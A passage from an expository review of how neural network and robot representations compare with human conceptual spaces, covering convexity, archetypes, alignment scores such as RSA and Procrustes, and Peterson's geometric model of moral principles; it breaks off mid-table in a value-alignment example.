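Each of these conditions holds on one side of a flat boundary, so the region is convex for the same reason as the cells around prototypes. A perfect Euclidean score in the last layer is therefore not evidence that the network has formed human-like concepts. Scores in earlier layers are informative, because the steps that follow those layers could produce regions of almost any shape.

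Gärdenfors argues that convexity helps people learn concepts from few examples. Tětková and colleagues looked for a similar benefit in networks and found that classes with more convex regions after pretraining tended to have higher accuracy after fine-tuning. The correlations were weak, at 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity, so convexity accounted for about 5% of the differences in accuracy between classes. Jensen (2025), in *peeking inside ai brains machines learn like us*, a university article about the later journal version, describes convexity as a predictor of performance after fine-tuning, but based on the 2023 correlations it would be a poor predictor for any single class.

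### Convex regions in the wrong places

A network can have perfectly convex classes and still arrange them in a way no person would. Apples, lemons, cars and aeroplanes could each fill a convex region, with the apples next to the cars and the lemons next to the aeroplanes. In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024) tested how closely convexity is related to agreement with human similarity judgements in six vision networks. They measured the convexity of 27 broad object categories, and how often each network picked the same odd one out as people had in the triplets of Hebart and colleagues.

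They then changed the networks in two ways: by fine-tuning them to classify photographs, and by applying a linear transformation, fitted to people's choices, to each network's space. The table gives the average changes in the last layer, in percentage points.

| Change to the network | Convexity | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to classify photographs | +26.9 | +0.6 |
| Transformation fitted to human judgments | +3.1 | +13.7 |

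Fine-tuning made the regions far more convex but barely changed average agreement with people. Results varied widely between networks. One gained 51.5 points of convexity and lost 0.7 points of agreement, while another gained 9.6 points of convexity and 10.0 of agreement. The two measures rose together through the first half of the layers, and agreement peaked around the middle of the network. An engineer who reads a robot's representation from the last layer may therefore miss the layers that agree best with people.

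These results show that convexity is a weak test of whether a robot shares its user's representation. The rule about blue mats already suggested this, because it is equally convex.

### Archetypes in a vision model

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed account of the geometry and ties it explicitly to Gärdenfors. The paper studies DINOv2, a vision network that learned from unlabelled images. The network divides an image into 256 patches and represents each patch as a token, a list of 768 numbers.

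Interpretability researchers often assume that a network represents a concept as a direction in its space, so that a token further along the "rabbit" direction is more rabbit-like. Fel and colleagues began with this assumption and trained a sparse autoencoder, a program that rebuilds each token from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Their dictionary had 32,000 directions, of which about eight were active for each token. Some of the features they found resembled human vision. Those the network used to estimate depth fell into three families, which match depth cues known from neuroscience. But to classify images, the network relied partly on features that respond everywhere in the image except on the object, and a person would be unlikely to describe a rabbit by such features.

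The directions also clustered more than the assumption predicts, and neighbouring patches blended smoothly into one another. Fel and colleagues therefore propose that each token is a sum of mixtures of archetypes, which are landmark points such as "rabbit" among animals or "brown" among colours:

x = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ, with zᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ zᵢⱼ = 1 for each group i.

Here aᵢⱼ is archetype j in group i, and zᵢⱼ is its share of the mixture. A patch showing a rabbit's ear might combine 0.8 rabbit and 0.2 cat from an animal group with 0.5 left and 0.5 right from a position group. The possible mixtures within one group fill a convex region with the archetypes at its corners.

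The mathematics of the network gives some support to this idea. DINOv2 is a transformer, a network whose attention heads combine information from different tokens. Each head outputs a weighted average of this information, with weights that are never negative and add up to one, and the network adds the outputs of several heads. The result of this step is therefore always a sum of convex mixtures, whatever the network has learned. But transformers also contain other steps, and the proof does not show that the archetypes are meaningful to people.

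In the experiments, about ten archetypes per image were enough to reconstruct the image's tokens as accurately as the sparse autoencoder did, and the archetypes fell into groups that tended to be active together. Straight lines between tokens quickly moved away from all real tokens, while routes through neighbouring tokens stayed close. Fel and colleagues count the last result in favour of their proposal, but it is ambiguous. A sum of convex regions is itself convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. The result therefore fits the proposal only if different tokens draw on different groups, which Fel and colleagues allow, or if real images fill only part of the region. They describe all of this evidence as preliminary.

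These archetypes also correspond only loosely to Gärdenfors's prototypes. In his theory, a prototype is the most central point of a concept's region, whereas the archetypes are at the corners. The average rabbit would be a prototype, and an exaggerated rabbit would be closer to an archetype.

Even if the proposal is right, the groups are hard to recover. A regular hexagon, for example, is both the sum of three line segments and the sum of two triangles, so someone who saw only the hexagon could not tell whether the network had mixed three pairs of archetypes or two sets of three. Fel and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity is general, and suggest that researchers could reduce it by examining the attention weights and earlier layers that produced the tokens.

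### Why unlabelled data do not fix the axes

Ambiguity about axes is an older problem in machine learning. In the late 2010s, many researchers hoped that a network could discover the separate factors behind its data, such as an object's size and colour, if training rewarded it for using statistically independent coordinates. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proved that this separation, called disentanglement, is impossible without further assumptions about the data and the network.

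The mug shows why. Suppose a robot watches thousands of carries in which tilt and speed vary independently, each following a normal distribution with a variance of one. A network could describe every carry by its tilt t and speed s, or by the rotated coordinates u = (t + s)/√2 and v = (s − t)/√2. The covariance of u and v is

(Var(s) − Var(t))/2 = 0,

and since both are normally distributed, this makes them independent too. Both descriptions generate exactly the same carries with exactly the same probabilities, so no amount of watching could favour tilt and speed. This is the rotation problem of multidimensional scaling again, except that here the data are observations instead of human judgments.

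Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models. The random starting values and the settings seemed to matter more than the disentanglement method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. Researchers then turned to training with a little extra information, such as a few labels or pairs of images that differ in only some factors. For the robot, a helpful pair would be two carries that differ only in tilt.

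Researchers can also build a conceptual space directly from labels. In *The Conceptual VAE*, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) start with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few coordinates and then reconstructs the image from them. They reserve separate coordinates for each domain, such as colour and shape, and represent each label, such as "red", as a bell-shaped distribution over its domain's coordinates. During training, images labelled "red" have to be encoded near the centre of that distribution. Each concept therefore has a centre, membership decreases away from it, and the points above any given degree of membership form a convex region. The method worked on simple pictures of coloured shapes, but someone had to choose the domains and supply the labels.

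Bechberger and Kühnberger (2022), in *Grounding psychological shape space in convolutional neural networks*, instead derived the target space from people's ratings of how alike line drawings are. They trained convolutional networks, a standard type of image network, to place new drawings in that space. The networks did best when they were trained to classify drawings at the same time, though performance depended quite strongly on how many dimensions the space had. Tětková and colleagues note that the study found good correspondences between human and machine representations of shape but did not examine whether concepts are convex in them. The study is still a step towards the specified shape domain that Gärdenfors needs to test his prediction about apples.

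### The dimensions networks use

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024; journal version 2025), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues treated the neural network VGG-16 as a participant in a psychology experiment. VGG-16 is an older image classifier that researchers often use as a model of human vision. For each of 20 million sets of three photographs, the researchers computed which two were most alike in the network's second-to-last layer and recorded the third as its odd one out. The same program then extracted 70 dimensions from the network's choices and 68 from the 4.7 million human choices.

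Many of the network's dimensions looked familiar, such as "food-related", "round" and "green". Two experts, who did not know which dimensions came from people, rated whether each one was mainly visual, mainly semantic (about what an object is rather than how it looks) or mixed. The human dimensions were mostly semantic, with only a few mixed, but the network had a much larger share of visual and mixed dimensions. Four other networks showed the same bias toward visual dimensions. The bias was weaker but still present in CLIP, which learned to match images with captions.

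The similarities computed from the two sets of dimensions had a correlation of 0.55. Correlations between individual dimensions reached 0.80 for the best matches and declined gradually for the rest. Even closely matched dimensions could differ in meaning. The network's animal dimension, for example, was very low for some photographs of animals and high for some cages and pieces of mesh. Mahner and colleagues had earlier applied standard interpretability techniques, such as highlighting the parts of an image that drive a dimension, and these had made the network's dimensions look coherent. A robot engineer who names a feature "distance from laptop" after looking at a few strong examples could be misled in the same way.

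The difference also affected choices. The researchers removed one dimension at a time and recorded how much the choice changed in each of 10 million triplets. Semantic dimensions mattered most for people, while visual or mixed ones mattered more for the network. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network made the same choice for different reasons, so agreement in behaviour is poor evidence that they share dimensions.

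### What retraining on human judgments gained

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tried to correct this kind of mismatch in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025). They first fitted a linear transformation that made the space of a large vision network reproduce the human odd-one-out choices, including how uncertain people were about them. They then used the transformed network as a teacher to label 10 million new triplets of photographs, and fine-tuned several other networks on these labels. This extended a limited set of human answers to a far larger set of images.

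To test the results, they collected new human judgments for three kinds of triplet. The table gives the percentage of triplets in which a network made the same choice as the majority of people. Random guessing would match the majority a third of the time.

| Triplet | Before retraining | After retraining | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects from broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
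| Objects from the same category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two objects from one class and one from another | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

A network can score higher than the agreement among people because its target is the majority answer, and individuals often give a different one. Retraining helped most with comparisons across broad categories, where the weakest network had done barely better than guessing. That network had placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, but after retraining it placed them near other animals. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two multimodal language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did about as well as or slightly better than the better vision networks had done before retraining. More recent models may do better.

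Retraining also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons when the networks had to classify images after seeing one labelled example per class. On photographs that image classifiers often get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Human structure therefore seems useful to a network even on tasks that don't involve judging similarity. However, Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that their models ignore context and differences between people, both of which matter a great deal for a task such as carrying a mug.

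This training fits only similarities, which do not change when the whole space is rotated, as in multidimensional scaling. So although the retrained networks judge similarity more as people do, their individual coordinates need not correspond to dimensions a person would recognise.

### Whether different learners converge

This retraining would be unnecessary if all capable learners ended up with the same concepts. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed a version of this idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, in posts on the forum LessWrong. The first part of the hypothesis is that a physical system usually affects distant things only through a small summary of its state. For instance, a gas affects a thermometer through its temperature, and the positions of single molecules hardly matter. The second part of the hypothesis is that people's everyday concepts are summaries of this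 kind and that many different kinds of learners will find them too.

The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024, predicts that networks' representations will grow more alike as the networks become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text. The proposed reason is that they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality.

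Some evidence supports the view that trained networks form human-like conceptual spaces. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions from varied networks and found some that recur across architectures and training goals, including dimensions that reflect meaning as well as simple image statistics. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but reports no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

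Other researchers doubt the measurements. Larger networks can score higher by chance, and researchers often compare many pairs of layers and report the best score. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared each similarity score with the scores produced by randomly shuffling which items belong together. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend towards greater similarity then largely disappeared for measures that compare whole spaces, but remained for measures that count how many nearest neighbours an item has in common in two networks. The networks became more similar in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are.

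This is a serious gap for a conceptual space, which represents similarity by distance. Suppose one network places a cup, a bowl and a jug at distances 1, 2 and 3 from a mug, and another places them at 1, 5 and 6. The mug has the same neighbours in the same order in both spaces, but the bowl is twice as far from it as the cup in the first and five times as far in the second. Knowing the neighbours also does not determine what lies between two objects, which convexity depends on.

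The dispute is open. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction can itself remove a trend when researchers apply it to the best score over many layers, so whole spaces may be converging after all. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that the apparent convergence may be partly due to spurious correlations. It also suggests that researchers may have to examine what representations do in tasks to develop a stronger version of the hypothesis.

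Networks could converge completely without becoming human-like. Mahner and colleagues found the same visual bias in all five of their networks, so networks can resemble one another in the same respect in which they differ from people. Similarly, two robots that learned from the same demonstrations might converge on the blue mat. The networks of Muttenthaler and colleagues had rather dissimilar structures at first, and became much more alike only after they were retrained with the same human-based teacher.

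### From image models to robot policies

Many robot policies inherit some of this geometry because they use existing image networks to process camera images. OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model from 2024, combines DINOv2 with SigLIP, another network in the study by Muttenthaler and colleagues. If those networks group objects by colour and texture, a policy built on them will initially do the same. An engineer could in principle replace them with the retrained versions, but Muttenthaler and colleagues tested those only on images.

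But a policy has to produce movements, and training it to do so can rearrange the representations it inherited. Two scenes that call for the same arm movement can end up close together without hurting the policy's performance, even if people find them very different. The best available analogy is the fine-tuning that Dorszewski and colleagues studied, which made classes much more convex without reliably making them more human-like. Robot training may well have the same effect on "careful" and "careless". Tětková and colleagues found convex regions in a wrist-sensor network, so such regions can form for movement data, but the network's four classes, such as sleeping and light activity, are far coarser than two ways of carrying a mug.

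Dimensions carry over less well. The human judgments in these studies concern photographs of objects, and a photograph of a mug cannot show how fast the mug is moving or whether the coffee is about to spill. Networks that predict the results of actions would be a closer comparison, but *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in such networks as "largely unexplored".

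Researchers have started to examine the internal workings of vision-language-action models. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) identifies directions in their activations that correspond to notions such as speed, and changes a robot's behaviour by strengthening them, without retraining. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) also studies these models' internal features. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, as Fel and colleagues did with DINOv2, and cites a 2026 study by Swann and colleagues that used them to find interpretable and steerable features.

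A direction for speed is encouraging because speed is one of the things the person watching the mug cares about. Steering is also stronger evidence than a label, because it shows that the policy uses the direction. It does not show that equal steps along the direction look equal to a person, or that no other feature of the policy mixes speed with the colour of the desk. Mahner and colleagues' method could help test this if researchers gave people and a policy the same triplets of filmed carries. No one appears to have done so yet.

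## How a robot's representation is scored against a human one

Ordinary training does not reliably give a network the dimensions people use, so an engineer needs a way to measure how far a particular robot's representation is from its user's. Bobu and colleagues propose this score in their 2024 review:

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(Φ_R)

A higher ψ means better alignment. As before, φ_R(o_R) and φ_H(o_H) are the robot's and the person's representations of the same events. The recovery map, the matrix F, estimates each of the person's numbers as a weighted sum of the robot's. The squared term measures how far this estimate is from the person's actual values, and Σ adds these errors over every sequence of states the two might encounter. The score uses whichever F makes the total smallest, then subtracts λ for every dimension of the robot's space, Φ_R.

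Suppose the person represents a carry by tilt, speed and distance from the laptop. A robot with the same three dimensions in other units scores −3λ, because F can convert the units. A robot with only tilt and speed has a dimension penalty that is smaller by one λ, but its score drops for every state in which F cannot recover the laptop's distance from tilt and speed.

### Four requirements in one formula

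Bobu and colleagues derive the score from four requirements. The robot's representation should be complete, capturing everything the person cares about, and the error term penalises gaps. It should be minimal, to keep out spurious correlations, which is the purpose of λ. The person's representation should be recoverable from it with little human effort, so F has to be linear. Finally, people should be able to understand the robot's representation. The formula has no term for this because the robot can use F to show its user examples labelled with its estimates of the user's dimensions.

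The penalty for extra dimensions works well for raw sensor data but badly for the blue desk mat. When Bobu and colleagues rescored earlier experiments, they set λ to 0.0001. At that value, the penalty would be about 0.2 for the 2,037 numbers that described one simulated arm movement in SIRL, and 0.0004 for the four features the simulated user cared about. A robot that represents the mat's position as one extra number is penalized only 0.0001, the same as for any other surplus dimension, even if its policy depends entirely on the mat.

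The right λ also depends on the units of φ_H. An error of half a centimetre adds 0.25 to the sum if the person's distances are in centimetres and 0.000025 if they are in metres. With λ at 0.0001, an extra dimension that removed this one error would be worth having if the distances were in centimetres but not if they were in metres.

Restricting F to linear maps is a compromise. An arbitrary function might recover φ_H from almost anything, including raw camera images, but fitting it would take a huge number of labelled examples from the user. Bobu and colleagues cite empirical work suggesting that linear maps are a good proxy for simple ones. However, a robot can score worse for using a different scale from the person's. Suppose the robot measures tilts of 0, 1 and 2 (in tens of degrees) and the person's unease grows with the square of the tilt, to 0, 1 and 4. The robot's measurements contain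 all the information needed, yet the best linear map multiplies them by 1.8 and leaves a squared error of 0.8.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they "do not offer a practical solution" to the problem they define. Nobody can search through all possible robot representations or directly observe a person's representation, φ_H. They intend the formula as a standard for judging practical methods.

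### What a linear map preserves

A measured conceptual space could take the place of φ_H. The review does not discuss convex regions or prototypes, but the algebra determines what happens to them. For any two points x and y in the robot's space, and any a between 0 and 1,

Fᵀ(ax + (1 − a)y) = aFᵀx + (1 − a)Fᵀy.

A linear map takes straight lines to straight lines and keeps any point that lies between two others between them, so convex regions stay convex and star-shaped regions stay star-shaped. If a prototype is the average of a concept's examples, the map also takes the robot's prototype to the person's. If the map is invertible, its inverse has the same properties.

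However, distances can change, and this can change the results of the nearest-prototype rule. The carry from the earlier example is 0.403 from both the careful and the careless prototype. One robot represents carries by tilt and ten times the speed, and another by speed and ten times the tilt. For each robot, F only has to divide one number by ten, so recovery is perfect and both score −2λ. But suppose each robot classifies the carry by distances in its own space.

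| Robot's space | Distance to careful | Distance to careless | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stretched tenfold | 4.00 | 2.03 | careless |
| Tilt stretched tenfold | 0.64 | 3.51 | careful |

The first robot in effect classifies every carry with a speed above about 0.5 as careless, and tilt hardly matters. The second robot's boundary is at a tilt of about 0.25, with speed hardly affecting the result. Both boundaries are straight, so both robots would also pass a convexity test.

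The stretched axis matters more for some robots than for others. If a robot's reward function is a weighted sum, it can compensate by giving that axis a tenth of the weight. A robot that compares each new carry with stored examples has to apply F first to correct for the stretch.

Duplicated units can stretch an axis without any explicit rescaling. If a network has 100 units that all respond to speed and one that responds to tilt, differences in speed count 100 times in the squared distance, which stretches the speed axis tenfold. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* gives a similar example, in which one system uses 99% of its neurons for signal A and 1% for signal B, and another does the reverse. The two systems would score as identical under a fitted linear map but as very dissimilar under a comparison of distances. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) also uses duplicated units to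 show that high linear similarity does not guarantee similar distances.

### The score depends on the states tested

The formula adds up errors over all possible states, but any real test uses a sample. Suppose the person tracks tilt t and distance from the laptop d, and the robot tracks tilt t and speed v. The engineer tests four states, written (t, v, d):

(0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1).

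The robot was always slow near the laptop and fast far from it, so v and d are equal in every state. The recovery map can therefore estimate d as v with zero error. The engineer would conclude that the robot represents the laptop's distance, although its representation has no such dimension.

The map fails on two more states. In (0, 1, 0) the mug moves fast right beside the laptop, and the map estimates the distance as 1 when it is 0. In (1, 0, 1) the mug moves slowly far away, and the map estimates the distance as 0 when it is 1. Refitting F to all six states halves the total squared error, from 2 to 1, but no map can remove it entirely, because (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0) are the same point in the robot's space and the person's values for them differ.

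An embedding with more dimensions is easier to fit by chance. If it has 50 dimensions and the engineer tests only 20 states, a linear map can usually reproduce any 20 sets of human values exactly, even random ones. The engineer should therefore fit F on some states and compute the error on others. This would still not have revealed that distance was missing if v and d had also varied together in the held-out states.

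Speech research gives an idea of how large such effects can be. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) compared 27 representations of speech, most of them from neural networks, with the distances between vowels on the first two formants. These formants define much the same space as the one Gärdenfors uses for vowels, and researchers can compute it from recordings without using the networks. In English, pretrained networks matched this space better than simple spectral features did, by 0.0545 on a correlation scale. But if two analysts each picked five vowel categories at random, the gaps they found would differ by 0.146 on average, more than twice the size of the gap itself.

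Going from five to 28 categories changed the average gap by only about 0.005, but small sets made rankings unreliable. Rankings of the 16 trained and spectral representations from two random sets of five vowels correlated at only 0.31, compared with 0.84 for sets of fourteen. Coarse categories also favored weak representations. Merging the 28 English categories into twelve raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 and those of the six strongest by only 0.03.

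These magnitudes apply to vowels and may not apply to robots. But a robot with a poor representation could pass a test that has only a few obviously careful and obviously careless carries, so such a test has the same weakness as a coarse set of vowels. An engineer who reports an alignment score should also list the carries used to compute it.

### Comparing distances instead

Another approach compares distances directly, without a recovery map. *What Matters to You?* (2023) does this for robots that learn from video. It describes a representation by which videos in each set of three it places closer together. The robot's representation is aligned with the person's when both place the same videos closer together. People can provide these judgments without having to state their own φ_H as a list of numbers.

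Neuroscientists more often use representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the person's table of distances, D, with the robot's, D′:

RSA = ρ(Dᵢⱼ, D′ᵢⱼ), over all pairs of carries i and j.

Here ρ is usually a rank correlation, so it depends only on the order of the distances, not their size, as *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) points out.

Procrustes fitting keeps the sizes. It lays one space over the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap:

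min_Q ‖XQ − Y‖².

The researcher centres both spaces and scales them to the same overall size. X then holds the robot's coordinates and Y the person's, with one row for each carry. Q may rotate or reflect the robot's space but not stretch it. If the two spaces have different numbers of dimensions, the researcher must first reduce them to a common number, and Khaous and Wisniewski note that the definition does not specify which number.

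Four carries are enough to compare these measures. They cover every combination of a tilt of 0 or 1 and a speed of 0 or 1, so they form a square in the person's space. For a perfect match, the recovery error and the Procrustes gap are 0 and RSA is 1.

| Robot's space | Recovery error | RSA | Procrustes gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Speed stretched by a tenth | 0 | 0.87 | 0.002 |
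| Speed stretched tenfold | 0 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| The two slow carries swapped | 1.33 | −0.50 | 1.00 |

RSA detects that the speed axis is stretched but not by how much, because both stretches put the six distances in the same order. With more carries, the two orders would begin to differ. An ordinary correlation, which uses the sizes of the distances, drops from 0.98 for the slight stretch to 0.50 for the tenfold one. None of the measures detects the rotation, so even a perfect score does not show that any one of the robot's coordinates corresponds to tilt.

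Gromov-Wasserstein matching, which paired colours between groups of people without using labels, can also compare a person with a robot. It finds the matches without information about which carry is which. The robot in the last row confuses level with tilted whenever the mug moves slowly, but its four points still form a perfect square, so the mismatch is zero. The engineer knows which carry is which and can check the matches. If they are wrong, the two spaces may have similar shapes but put different carries in the same places. Several matches fit a square equally well, so the engineer needs a less symmetrical set of carries for this check.

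### What alignment studies have measured

Few studies have applied such scores to robots. In their review, Bobu and colleagues report one of the larger gains, from *Latent Space Alignment Using Adversarially Guided Self-Play* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2022), where embeddings learned with human supervision aligned as much as 60% better than raw observations.

The 60% figure needs caution because the experiments in the original paper make a different comparison. Tucker and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce the internal code of an existing partner network using 4 to 32 examples, and compared two training methods. One method added a further network trained to distinguish the new codes from the partner's, and trained the new network to make them harder to distinguish. This method produced codes closer to the partner's on all four tasks, which involved handwritten digits and recordings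 of people placing bolts on a table. The figure in the review may reflect the gap between the two methods. Either way, the partners were networks, so the results are weak evidence of how well an embedding would match a person's representation.

Their score is stricter than ψ because it has no recovery map. It is the average squared distance between two agents' codes for the same input, divided by the average for randomly paired inputs. Two agents whose spaces differed only in their units would score badly. The researchers used a second test, in which one agent encodes an input and the other classifies it from the code. The same training method did better on both tests, though the differences were smaller on the second.

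Only the second test involves people. Online workers saw an image of a digit and picked, from up to five codes, the one most likely to make the network classify it correctly. They were right in 68% of 50 answers with the better training method and 26% of 80 with the other. But the researchers had designed the codes, for example by arranging the digits like the keys of a telephone. The workers were learning the researchers' space, so the result does not show that the networks had learned the space the workers already had in mind.

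In the review, Bobu and colleagues also rescored two robot-arm studies. For φ_H, they used the features the experimenters had specified, so the scores measure only how well the robots learned those features. In the 2022 study of learned features, a set of features that people had taught one at a time had a third of the alignment error of raw observations. This advantage disappeared when the features were noisy. In SIRL, embeddings trained on similarity answers aligned better than raw observations or embeddings trained without human input, but did badly when there were too few answers.

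### Whether a good score predicts behaviour

A high score would be of little use if the robot still behaved in ways its user disliked, and representations and behavior can be only loosely linked. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that two agents can behave alike with different representations, just as two sorting algorithms can produce the same sorted list by entirely different steps. They also cite a 2023 study by Sucholutsky and Griffiths in which image models with either very high or very low alignment to people learned new categories from fewer examples than models in between. Raising a low score a little might therefore make a model worse at learning from few examples.

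In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) examined a further problem with fitted maps. They fitted a linear map from each of 20 vision networks to about 4.5 million of the human odd-one-out choices that Hebart and colleagues had collected. They then used each fitted network to generate a set of artificial choices about as inconsistent as people's. They refitted all 20 networks to each set and checked whether the network that had generated it predicted it best.

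The comparison often failed to identify the network that had generated the data. Even with 4.2 million artificial choices, it picked the right network less than 80% of the time, and with 100,000 choices it did so less than half the time. It repeatedly picked one network when another had generated the data. Adding ten more candidates lowered the success rate to about 70%. The networks that the researchers had to change most to fit the human data tended to be the hardest to identify.

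Avitan and Golan also varied how flexible the map was. With no map, the networks predicted human choices worst but were easiest to tell apart. Predictions improved when the map could only reweight each network's dimensions, and improved further when it could also mix them, but each improvement made the networks harder to tell apart. With the most flexible map, several networks came close to the best possible score on the human data, and none was significantly better than all the rest.

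In conceptual spaces, reweighting corresponds to changing dimension weights, which people do all the time. Mixing dimensions changes what the dimensions are. The recovery map in ψ may do both, so the robot's space could score well and still differ greatly from the user's. A stricter test would allow only reweighting, but it makes sense only if the robot's coordinates already correspond to quality dimensions, and an embedding's coordinates usually don't.

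Measures based on distances may predict behaviour better than linear maps do. *Contravariance Theory* cites a 2024 study by Bo and colleagues in which RSA and a related measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), correlated more strongly with behavioural measures than did ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear map. But Davari and colleagues showed in 2023, as Khaous and Wisniewski recount, that CKA can be changed to almost any value without much change in what a network computes.

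All this evidence comes from networks that process images or speech. No study appears to have tested whether any of these scores predicts how well a robot's movements suit its user. The results so far give some reason to prefer comparing distances over using a freely fitted map, but very little reason to rely on a single score.

### Checking dimensions, distances and regions

The theory of conceptual spaces suggests checking three things separately. The first is whether the robot has the person's dimensions, which the recovery map F helps test. The engineer needs carries in which the dimensions vary independently, including fast ones close to the laptop, and should measure the error on combinations not used to fit F. Moving the blue mat should leave the robot's estimates and classifications unchanged. A large error that persists after refitting suggests that the robot lacks a dimension or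 uses a very different scale. If a dimension is missing, the user would have to teach the robot a new feature.

Next, the engineer can ask the user how different the carries are and compare the answers with the robot's distances, using Procrustes fitting or another measure that accounts for the size of the distances. This would detect the two robots with the stretched axes. Changing the dimension weights may be enough to correct them, without new features.

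But a robot and its user, like two people, can agree on dimensions and distances and still draw a concept's boundary in different places. The engineer therefore has to ask the user to sort carries into careful and careless, and compare the answers with the robot's classification. The most informative carries lie near the boundary or between two that the user has already approved. The latter also test whether the concept is convex. If several versions of the robot are available, the engineer can also follow Avitan and Golan's advice and choose carries on which the versions disagree.

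The engineer should run all three checks on the representation the policy uses, and then watch the robot move. A policy can act without using every part of its representation, so even a perfect φ_R would not guarantee that the arm stays away from the laptop.

A small version of this is practical. Two levels each of tilt, speed, laptop distance and mat position give 16 carries, which form 120 pairs. With ten-second films, one user could watch every pair in 40 minutes. But with only two levels, the engineer cannot tell whether the user's scale is uneven. Three levels of everything except mat position could reveal this, but they give 54 carries and 1,431 pairs, so the engineer would have to show each user only a selection.

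## Moral principles as regions of a conceptual space

Some of what a user wants from a robot, such as treating people fairly or respecting their decisions, is not a physical quantity like tilt or speed. Martin Peterson (2017), a philosopher then at Texas A&M University, proposed a geometric method for moral problems and named Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces as its inspiration. *The Ethics of Technology: A Geometric Analysis of Five Moral Principles* gives the full account. Peterson applied the method to AI in 2019 and later worked with Gärdenfors on how to measure whether an AI system shares human values.

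### Five principles and their paradigm cases

In Peterson's space, a point is a choice situation, such as whether to launch a space shuttle after an engineer has warned of a leak. Distance represents how morally different two situations are. The method builds on Aristotle's advice to treat like cases alike. Verheyen and Peterson (2020) explain in *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?* that a principle that applies to one case also applies to any case that is the same in all morally relevant respects. Each principle has one or more paradigm cases as its prototypes. A new case comes under the principle with the nearest prototype, so the principles divide the space into Voronoi cells, just as "careful" and "careless" divided the space of ways to carry the mug.

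| Principle | A use of technology is right only if |
|---|---|
| Cost-benefit | its benefits exceed its costs by more than those of any alternative |
| Precautionary | people take reasonable measures against uncertain but non-negligible threats |
| Sustainability | it causes no significant long-term loss of natural, social or economic resources |
| Autonomy | the people it affects keep their independence, self-governance and freedom |
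| Fairness | it leads to no unfair inequalities among the people it affects |

The list can be revised, for instance if a case turns up that is far from every prototype. Peterson describes two ways to choose the prototypes. A designer can fix them in advance, or let their positions depend on the cases to which people have applied each principle so far, perhaps by averaging those cases. Averaged prototypes can follow changes in moral practice, but they also shift with a run of bad judgments, which fixed prototypes do not.

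### Doing without a utility function

Many proposals for aligning AI rely on a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The designer or a learning program must then determine how bad a broken promise is compared with a spilled coffee. Peterson's method requires only paradigm cases and judgments of similarity.

Peterson also points out that numerical utility functions cannot represent every moral view. If a theory ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, its utility function would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. Theories that rank some options as infinitely better than others raise a similar problem. Peterson leaves open whether some utility function could reproduce the results of the geometric method, but considers this irrelevant because the designer would not have to write that function down.

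However, the method saves less work than this suggests. The nearest prototype determines which principle applies, but not what to do. Under the cost-benefit principle, the machine still has to add up the benefits and costs of every alternative, which requires something much like a utility function. Under the other principles, it has to know which precautions are reasonable or which inequalities are unfair. All five principles also give only a necessary condition, so an action could satisfy the relevant principle and still be wrong.

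### A degree of alignment

Peterson and Gärdenfors published *How to measure value alignment in AI* in *AI and Ethics* in 2024, and Peterson followed it in 2025 with *Aligning Technology with Human Values: The Measurement Problem*. The following example, which comes from neither paper, uses only the nearest-prototype rule to show how moral regions could be used to measure the degree of alignment.

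Suppose the moral space for a household robot is a line. The prototype for the precautionary principle is at 0 and the prototype for autonomy is at 10, so the boundary is at 5. The table shows where people and two robots place four requests.

| Request | People | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry hot coffee past a sleeping cat | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Bring wine to a user who has started a new medicine | 4 | 1 | 5.5 |
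| Bring a third coffee to a user who meant to drink less | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Bring a book that the user's family dislikes | 9 | 9 | 9 |

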